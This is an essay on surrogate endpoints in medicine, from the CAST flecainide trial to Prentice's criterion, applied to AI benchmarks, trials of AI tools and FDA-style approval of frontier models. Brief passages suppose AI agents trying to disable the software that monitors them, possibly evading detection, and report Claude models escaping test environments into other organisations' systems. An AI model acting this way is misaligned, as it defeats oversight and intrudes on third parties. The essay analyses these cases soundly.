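After a heart attack, many people have premature ventricular beats, in which the heart's main pumping chambers contract too early. Hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms in the late 1960s, and doctors treated these beats because they might lead to the chaotic rhythms that cause sudden death. Doctors did this for two decades without trial evidence that the treatment helped, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*.

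Doctors reasonably expected encainide and flecainide to save lives because the drugs effectively suppressed ventricular arrhythmias. Fleming and DeMets's 1996 review, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, put the risk of death from cardiac complications at almost four times higher in people with these arrhythmias.

The FDA had approved both drugs for arrhythmias that threatened life or caused symptoms, but many doctors also prescribed them to suppress benign extra beats. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes how this use had become extremely popular, and how advertisements in medical journals played down the drugs' risk of causing dangerous rhythms. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs in April 1989.

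### The trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient to find one that suppressed the arrhythmia. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results of this phase for the first 2,309 patients. The drugs suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75%), and only these patients went on to a randomised, blinded comparison with a placebo.

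This selection tested the theory under the most favourable conditions, because everyone in the randomised phase had a marker that responded to treatment. The table shows outcomes over an average of ten months for patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. The later totals come from NEJM Journal Watch (1991) and from Fleming and DeMets.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
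|---|---|---|
| **1989 report:** patients | 730 | 725 |
| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| **1991 report:** patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

About 26 of the 755 treated patients would have died at the placebo group's death rate. The drugs therefore seem to have killed about 37 people, or one patient in 20, within ten months. A safety board independent of the investigators and the manufacturers saw the early figures in April 1989, and the investigators stopped both drugs that month. They continued to test a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that they stopped because too many patients had died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and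 a long-term benefit had become unlikely.

An ordinary doctor could hardly have noticed the harm. With 20 such patients, the doctor would have seen about one additional death in ten months, among people already at risk, while the extra beats disappeared from nearly every recording.

Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, repeat a figure of more than 50,000 deaths for flecainide. If 200,000 people had faced the same extra risk as the trial's patients, the drugs would have killed about 9,700 of them in ten months. At that rate, 50,000 deaths would have taken about four years. But many people taking the drugs were unlike the trial's patients, and their risk may have been higher or lower.

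Philosophers of medicine often cite this case to show that statistical evidence is better than reasoning about how a drug works. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes an objection by Holman, who blames the financial interests of the drug companies and thinks we can learn little from the case about the two kinds of evidence in general. Holman may be right about why so many doctors believed in the drugs, but it still took a randomised trial to find out that they were wrong.

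### Why a marker that predicts death can mislead

Fleming and DeMets write that "a correlate does not a surrogate make", and explain several ways a marker can fail. It may be only a sign of the disease. If a scarred heart causes both the extra beats and the deaths, a drug can stop the extra beats and leave the scar. Or the disease may kill in several ways, only one of which involves the marker. Most importantly, in their view, the drug may do something harmful that has nothing to do with the disease and doesn't affect the marker.

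Whether lowering cholesterol saves lives depends on the treatment. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets, hormones and drugs, which lowered cholesterol by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later Scandinavian trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. A doctor who looked only at cholesterol would have approved of both simvastatin and the older treatments, even though the older treatments did not reduce overall mortality.

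Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave a strict definition. A marker is a surrogate for an outcome if a valid test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on the marker is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the outcome. To make this usable, Prentice required that once we know a patient's marker, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the patient's risk:

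$$\lambda_T\{t;\,S(t),\,x\} = \lambda_T\{t;\,S(t)\}.$$

Here $\lambda_T$ is the death rate at time $t$ among patients still alive, $S(t)$ is the history of the marker up to time $t$, and $x$ is the treatment. The marker must also carry some information about the risk, so $\lambda_T\{t;\,S(t)\}$ has to differ from $\lambda_T(t)$. This second condition is usually easy to meet, so a marker that fails as a surrogate usually fails the first.

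In an invented trial, 1,000 patients get a new drug and 1,000 get a placebo. The marker is a calm heartbeat after one month.

| | Calm: patients | Calm: deaths | Irregular: patients | Irregular: deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 300 | 6 (2%) | 700 | 56 (8%) | 62 (6.2%) |
| Drug | 800 | 72 (9%) | 200 | 30 (15%) | 102 (10.2%) |

In both groups, patients with a calm heartbeat are less likely to die, and the drug gives far more patients a calm heartbeat. Someone who knew only the placebo group's death rates would predict $800 \times 2\% + 200 \times 8\% = 32$ deaths on the drug, about half as many as on placebo. But the drug is toxic and adds 7 percentage points to every patient's risk of death. The calmer heartbeats prevent 30 deaths and the toxicity causes 70, so 40 more people die than on placebo. Prentice's criterion fails here because a patient with a calm heartbeat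 has a 2% risk on placebo and a 9% risk on the drug.

A drug can do harm even when it has no side effects. Yin and colleagues retell an example in which the drug affects survival only through the heartbeat. For 30% of patients, a calm heartbeat is vital, and the drug makes it less common among them (79% instead of 98%). The other 70% survive about equally well either way, and the drug calms nearly all of them (99% instead of 2%). Overall, the share of patients with a calm heartbeat rises from 31% to 93%, while survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%. A calm heartbeat is good for patients on average, and the drug makes it more common, but only among those whose survival barely depends on it.

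Survival data from both groups would expose the problem in either example, but researchers use a surrogate to avoid collecting those data. They also can't validate a marker once and then use it for every treatment, because whether Prentice's criterion holds depends on the treatments. Prentice thought blood pressure might be an adequate surrogate for comparing blood-pressure drugs but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

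### How surrogates have held up since

Regulators still rely on surrogates, and the evidence behind them is uneven. The FDA publishes a table of markers that companies may use as main endpoints, including 37 for chronic diseases other than cancer. *Biomarkers Supporting Drug Approvals Lack Strong Supporting Data, Study Says* (FDAnews, 2024) reports that researchers found no meta-analysis linking 22 of those 37 to outcomes that patients care about. The 22 markers may still be valid, but this sort of check is missing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* notes that FDA officials now say they also consider other evidence, such as signs that the marker lies on the causal pathway of the disease, though doctors in the 1980s would also have said that extra heartbeats lay on the causal pathway.

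Cancer drugs provide a better test because companies have to run further trials after approval. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, while the company tests whether the drug has a clinical benefit. HealthDay's *AACR*, a news report from a cancer research meeting, describes a study of 46 such approvals with more than five years of follow-up. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in the confirmatory trials, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. It must therefore have converted at least nine without a demonstrated benefit. Companies had withdrawn another 22%. However, for approvals granted between 2013 and 2017, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, as AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports.

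The argument for surrogates is that people also die while waiting for slower trials to finish. NIH, the American government's medical research agency, points out that trials using surrogates are easier, faster and cheaper. This is often because they need far fewer patients. Fleming and DeMets give the example of a drug meant to prevent prostate cancer. A trial that waited for symptoms or deaths could have needed more than 50,000 men, and using biopsies instead cut that number to a third. Fleming and DeMets accept surrogates for deciding whether a drug is promising enough for a large trial, but rarely as conclusive evidence that it works.

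The FDA's 2021 approval of aducanumab (Aduhelm) for Alzheimer's disease was especially contentious. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. One of its two large trials found slower mental decline at the high dose and the other did not, and the FDA's outside advisers opposed approval. The agency granted accelerated approval anyway because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help people with a fatal disease and few treatments. AJMC's *Concerns persist over reliance on surrogate endpoints in FDA accelerated approvals* cites an article that called the decision "a precipitous turning point for the FDA". The manufacturer, Biogen, abandoned the drug in 2024 before completing the confirmatory trial, so its benefit remains unproven. A related drug, lecanemab, also clears amyloid and modestly slowed decline in a large trial, which gives some support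 to the FDA's use of amyloid as a marker.

Whether a marker predicts survival is an engineering problem, since a big enough trial can answer it, but choosing which outcome to judge a drug by can be a conceptual problem. Fleming and DeMets describe flosequinan, a heart-failure drug that let patients exercise more but raised their death rate by 43%. Being able to climb the stairs matters to patients in its own right, and some might accept a shorter life in return. A patient could have accepted every figure in the trial and still disagreed with the manufacturer's decision to withdraw the drug.

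### Benchmark scores as surrogates

A company that buys an AI model wants its staff to do better work, but it often judges the model by a benchmark score. In Prentice's terms, the score is $S$, the better work is the true outcome, and $x$ is the choice of model. The criterion requires that two models with equal scores be equally useful, however their developers produced them. It fails if only one developer has trained its model on questions similar to the benchmark's, just as it fails when a drug steadies the heartbeat but is toxic to the patient.

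A score that passes this test for models working alone may still mislead about how well people do when they use those models. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes a similar point about systems that score people. Even if such a system predicts outcomes accurately, acting on its scores may not improve those outcomes, because that depends on how people and institutions respond.

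Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

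When the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action. They were worse at identifying conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times higher.

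The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Many participants then failed to pick out the right suggestion, perhaps because only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were correct. The models also gave inconsistent advice: when two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

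Benchmarks would not have predicted this, because the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with the models' help. When a language model played the participants, the results were better than the real ones and only weakly related to them.

All three models date from April or May 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots, which may be much better at asking about missing symptoms. The participants were also acting out a script, and people with a real headache might describe it more carefully. The finding most likely to last is that a model's score on a complete written case can be a bad surrogate for what happens when a patient has to supply the facts.

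Microsoft's newer system, MAI-DxO, has to ask for the facts itself. In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, and describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These large differences make it hard to argue that AI is good only at exam questions. But the simulations didn't include patients who panic, forget when their pain started or ignore advice. The study didn't test whether real patients would get the right diagnosis, whether doctors would do better with the system's help, or whether anyone would be healthier as a result.

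### Programmers with and without AI

Programming shows a similar gap between what a tool can do and what people achieve with it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected to save time, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so their impressions were also a poor surrogate for their actual speed.

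The confidence interval for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%, and the AI tools tested are now obsolete. METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives the results for 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown.

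METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If people withhold the tasks on which AI helps them most, a trial of the remaining tasks will underestimate the benefit. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. A drug trial would have the same problem if patients were so sure of the drug that they refused to risk getting the placebo.

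Time per task is itself a surrogate for useful software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Measuring coding activity instead of releases could therefore have made the benefit look six times as large. A 30% increase is still substantial, and downloads may depend more on how much software people want than on how good it is.

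### What a trial of an AI tool establishes

Random assignment supports the causal claim that giving these people this tool in this setting changed this outcome by about this much. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials and treats a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. METR's first result therefore applies to experts working in familiar code with tools from early 2025. Even at the time, applying it to beginners writing a new program would have been a mistake.

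Some of the guidelines deal with problems that drug trials rarely have. Developers may update a model halfway through a study, so researchers should use the same version throughout. Under CONSORT-AI, an extension of the reporting standard for medical trials, researchers should likewise state which version of the algorithm they tested and how they handled updates. Participants in the control group may also use a chatbot at home without telling the researchers.

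Many trials of medical AI are under way, but few are like CAST. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, counted 8,532 registered studies, of which 30.5% were randomised. Another 38% were still testing algorithms on old data. Rokach warns that such trials often evaluate "moving targets". The CAST result still applies to flecainide because the molecule is the same today as in 1989, but a chatbot may no longer be available by the time a journal publishes its trial.

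Researchers can partly get around this by studying what changes slowly, such as patients' tendency to leave out symptoms. Testing whether a new model draws those symptoms out would be much quicker than repeating the whole trial. But this test would also be a surrogate, so researchers would have to check occasionally that it still predicts good decisions.

### Harms without an endpoint

CAST needed fewer than 1,500 patients to expose encainide and flecainide because death was common among them. Rare harms require far larger trials. Suppose that a chatbot doubles the yearly rate of some mental-health crisis from $p_1 = 1$ in 10,000 users to $p_2 = 2$ in 10,000. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs roughly

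$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 235{,}000$$

people for a year. With 100 million users, the same chatbot would cause 10,000 extra crises a year. A large company could run a trial of this size, since it can randomly give different versions of a product to different users, but it would also need a way to find out who had a crisis.

Delayed harms are also hard to study because AI models are replaced so often. Doctors who rely on AI for ten years might lose the ability to diagnose without it, but by the time a trial established this, they would have used many models, most of them no longer on sale. Researchers could instead test the doctors' unaided skill every few months and find out later whether early declines predicted lasting ones.

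In principle, more people and more time would solve both problems, but they would not help with a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic. Nobody could ethically wait for the outcome, and a pandemic would kill people in the control group too. Prentice's criterion compares death rates among patients with the same marker value, so nobody can check it for an event that has never happened. An evaluator who reports that a model scored low on a test of dangerous knowledge is using a surrogate that no one has validated against the outcome.

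Evaluators can test individual steps on the way to a disaster, for instance by measuring whether a model helps novices with harmless laboratory work. They can also count near misses, such as attempts by AI agents to switch off the software that monitors them. A developer might retrain its agents and see detected attempts fall from 50 a month to 5. That drop could mean that the agents have become safer or that they have become better at avoiding detection.

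## Proposals to approve AI models as drugs are approved

Some people want developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it, because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a safety test predicts one. Drug companies already face a similar requirement. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) calls this system "approval regulation". A regulator requires a firm to run experiments on a new product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may sell it.

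### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order to keep such models from the public until they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The White House soon softened this position, and Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text and, as Newsday reported, did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

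The order Trump signed on 2 June is much weaker than Hassett's remark suggested. Executive Order 14409, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the president couldn't have created a licensing system without a new law or existing statutory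 power.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos and a related model, Fable, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it could not enforce this, so it shut the models down for everyone (Londoño, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, 2026). Fable was available again within weeks. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July it had permission for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing in all but name. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, agrees, as does the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

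The government finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. That month Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*).

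Congress has not passed any proposal to approve AI models as drugs are approved. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals for the most advanced models as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Only one, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

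### Six conditions that a drug meets

A drug company asks to sell a fixed product for a stated use. It shows that the product beats a comparator on an agreed endpoint in a sample of independent patients, and it keeps reporting problems after sales begin. A general-purpose language model does not easily meet any of these six conditions, though some of the problems can be fixed.

A drug's molecule doesn't change after approval, but a developer can update a model every few weeks. Carpenter finds it hard even to say which models a regulator should treat as products. Low-rank adaptation, which modifies a model by training a small set of extra values, can produce any number of variants. If every variant needs approval, inspectors will have too many to examine properly, and if variants are exempt, dangerous ones may go unexamined. A model with ten optional tools can run in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ configurations,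 even before counting differences in prompts. Fable returned with new safeguards that sent more requests to weaker models, so it was no longer quite the product that the government had objected to.

Law could deal with most of this. A regulator could approve one version with one set of tools and require a new review after any major change. Developers would argue about which changes are major, but they could rerun the tests to find out. The rule would be much harder to enforce for models whose weights anyone can download and modify.

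The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, weighing its benefits and risks for those patients. Severe nausea may be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a headache pill. Software with a narrow purpose can go through the same process. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for taking approval of frontier AI seriously, reports that the FDA had approved over 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. But a general-purpose model can do many things, from writing a speech to attacking a network, and the developer doesn't know which of them a customer will ask for.

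A regulator could ignore a model's uses and test for a few dangerous abilities, as the executive order does for hacking. But defenders also need the ability to find flaws in software so that they can fix them. The people at risk may also differ from the people who benefit. A patient bears most of the risk of taking a pill, whereas a hospital that suffers an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. With more money, testers could establish how large the benefits and risks are, but not how much risk to strangers a benefit to users can justify.

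Drug regulators mostly know what can go wrong. Carpenter's example is liver damage, for which researchers have a whole set of measurements. If the possible harms $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ never happen together, their probabilities simply add up:

$$P(A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \cdots) = P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \cdots$$

A drug with a 0.2% risk of liver failure and a 0.1% risk of a dangerous heart rhythm then has a 0.3% risk of one or the other. For an AI model, some harms may have no known probability, which Carpenter calls Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. Others may be left out because nobody has imagined them yet. In either case, a regulator that adds up the known probabilities will underestimate the total risk.

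Carpenter says that it took a century or more to identify most of the risks in medicine. Research could lengthen the list of known AI risks too, and regulators could start with harms that nobody disputes, such as break-ins to computer networks. They would still have to decide whether lost jobs or emotional dependence on a chatbot belong on the list. Even for the undisputed harms, a test of a model's ability is only a surrogate endpoint.

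The condition about independent patients is more technical. One patient's recovery normally tells a statistician little about another's, so a thousand patients provide a thousand pieces of evidence. Test conversations with a model often share a scenario. If $n$ conversations come in groups of $m$ per scenario, and outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

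independent ones. A thousand conversations built from 20 scenarios, with 50 in each group and $\rho = 0.5$, are worth about 39. Money can buy more scenarios. However, a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on all of them, while a drug that harms one patient may be safe for the next.

Carpenter considers the reply that AI testing should resemble a bank stress test, which looks for breaking points and doesn't need a large sample. He thinks this could reduce the mismatch, but he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a product's release. Someone would have to decide which results should block a model's release.

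Choosing a comparator is hard, even though a tester can run an old model and a new one on identical tasks. Suppose that novices succeed at a dangerous laboratory task 5% of the time with a search engine, 20% with a foreign model that anyone can download, and 22% with the new American model. The new model adds 17 percentage points of risk compared with the search engine, but only 2 compared with the foreign model. The second comparison is more realistic if the foreign model is really available. But if every new model is allowed to add 2 points to the success rate with its predecessors, ten approvals could add 20 points without any model failing the test. A perfect trial would measure all these differences, but the regulator would still have to choose which one to base approval on.

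After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects, can demand more trials and can take a drug off the market. A developer that runs a model on its own computers is in some ways better placed than a drug company, because it can monitor use directly and withdraw the model overnight. The law could require it to report what it finds. Carpenter's main worry here is that the businesses that adapt and deploy models could be far too numerous to supervise. Doctors and malpractice suits police how people use drugs, but AI has few equivalents so far.

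Some accidents also happen before release. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A veto on release would have come too late to prevent these. The FDA starts supervising earlier. A company must register an experimental drug with the agency before testing it on people, and a law could impose a similar duty on AI developers.

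### What Carpenter and Ezell conclude

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, identify four reasons why drug approval is a weak fit for AI: the product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread from one place to another, and many organisations share the work over a model's life. They conclude that simply copying drug approval would be a mistake, but they don't rule out approval for AI. Better evaluation methods and lessons from other kinds of AI regulation could help overcome some of the problems.

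Carpenter's earlier draft suggests trying parts of the system without creating a new agency, partly because AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. The executive order could turn out to be such an experiment. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" but builds a government benchmark for dangerous ability, which a mandatory system would need.

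This reading of the analogy seems right. As Carpenter says, regulators, patent law and the medical profession helped to create most of the six conditions over decades. A law could likewise create a registered model version or a duty to report incidents. It could not create agreement about acceptable risk in the same way, but it could name someone to decide what risk is acceptable.

### The case for approval, and the case against

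The strongest argument for requiring approval is that it keeps untested models off the market, which moves the burden of proof from critics to developers. Without it, a developer may sell a model that nobody has tested, and critics have to show that the model is dangerous. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued for this approach in *Safe before sale* (2023). Carpenter quotes its recommendation that regulators have powers to "require evidence generation" from developers and from the companies that deploy their models.

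Requiring evidence can be valuable even when the regulator approves the product. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group, credits the FDA with helping to build a whole field of knowledge about drugs. Economic models that Carpenter helped to develop support part of this argument. If the regulator's standard for launching a product is higher than the firm's own, the firm has a reason to run more experiments. A firm with other products in development also wants to keep the regulator's trust. But companies will produce the evidence the regulator asks for, so a badly chosen benchmark would give them a reason to spend a lot of money on the wrong thing.

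Opponents doubt that governments should have the power to block AI models at all. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro, who writes for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argues that AI models are information products, more like publications than drugs, and that the United States has long rejected government approval of speech before publication. The analogy works for a model that writes political essays, but it is less convincing for an agent that breaks into a hospital's network, since a regulator can test for that without reading the model's opinions. Still, a government that can block models for safety reasons may be tempted to block them for other reasons too.

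Castro also expects delay, citing new aircraft, whose safety reviews take five to nine years. American experience with AI is too short to show whether its reviews would take that long. GPT-5.6 got clearance 12 days after its limited launch, but nobody outside the process knows how thorough the review was. A statutory deadline could limit the delay if the agency had enough staff to meet it.

Castro's point about foreign competition is harder to answer. Requiring approval in the United States would not stop other countries from releasing models that anyone can download, so it might burden American companies without reducing the risk much. This objection is weaker the further those models lag behind the best American ones. If a new American model can do something dangerous that no available model can, delaying it gives people time to repair vulnerable software. Castro would rather the government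 worked on those repairs and on voluntary testing with developers.

Londoño expects a formal approval system to bring political favouritism and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. But he thinks the informal system may be worse. A regulator acting under a law passed by Congress would have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. The government justified its controls on Fable with verbal evidence, according to Londoño, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to have them lifted. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, also wants Congress to provide for disclosure and judicial review. It disagrees with Londoño about how much regulation AI needs, but both have reason to prefer written rules after the events of June.

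### Examiners without licences

External auditing, one part of the older model, is spreading without a licensing law. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Mascellino describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors.

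Some developers had already given outside evaluators access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

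OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An examiner with an employee's access might see the abandoned versions and failed tests that selective reporting hides. Redactions are reasonable when a report describes how to make a weapon or break into a system. But readers can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company, so it would help if a second body could read the full text, as the STREAM standard recommends for developers' own reports.

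Comparing the examiners at AI companies with bank examiners is too generous. American government agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, by Carpenter's count, and a bank can't refuse them. But those examiners cover a whole industry, so six people at one company isn't unreasonably few. The more important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI chose their examiners and agreed the terms with them. A law could require developers to give examiners access, fund the examiners from a levy on all developers and let a public body assign them. These measures wouldn't require a licence for each model.

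### What a secret test can miss

Examiners and regulators like secret tests because developers can't train for questions they haven't seen. A market simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that secrecy can have a side effect. In the simulation, six developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, while investors, a regulator and the press react to events. Language models make the strategic decisions for the developers, investors and regulator in some runs, and simple rules make them in others.

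Each developer's model has six abilities, such as coding and knowledge, and each of 13 benchmarks weights them differently. Customers' satisfaction depends on the abilities they need. The researchers measured the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match it, then replaced the public benchmarks with private ones. In the runs with language models, the gap shrank on 10 benchmarks and grew on 3, including those for clinical and legal reasoning.

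The explanation is simple. In the simulation, a private version weights the abilities slightly differently from the public one. If $c$ is the list of a model's abilities and $w$ the list of weights, the score changes by roughly

$$c \cdot (w_{\text{private}} - w_{\text{public}}).$$

Suppose a model scores 0.5 for medical knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning. On a public clinical test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, its overall score is 0.605. If the private version weights them equally, the same model scores 0.65, although it is no more useful to a doctor.

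The simulation can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the weights themselves. When they kept the weights fixed and made only the reporting private, no benchmark's gap grew consistently. They present their results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards, and say it is unclear whether the mechanism would operate under FDA-style gatekeeping. The simulation is still a useful warning that a test can measure the wrong mix of skills even if it is impossible to cheat on.

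Outsiders can't check the government's classified benchmark for this fault. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They could check whether the benchmark measures the skills real attackers need. The federation would leave the final authorisation to the security agencies, which would still have to decide how much of that skill to allow in an approved model.
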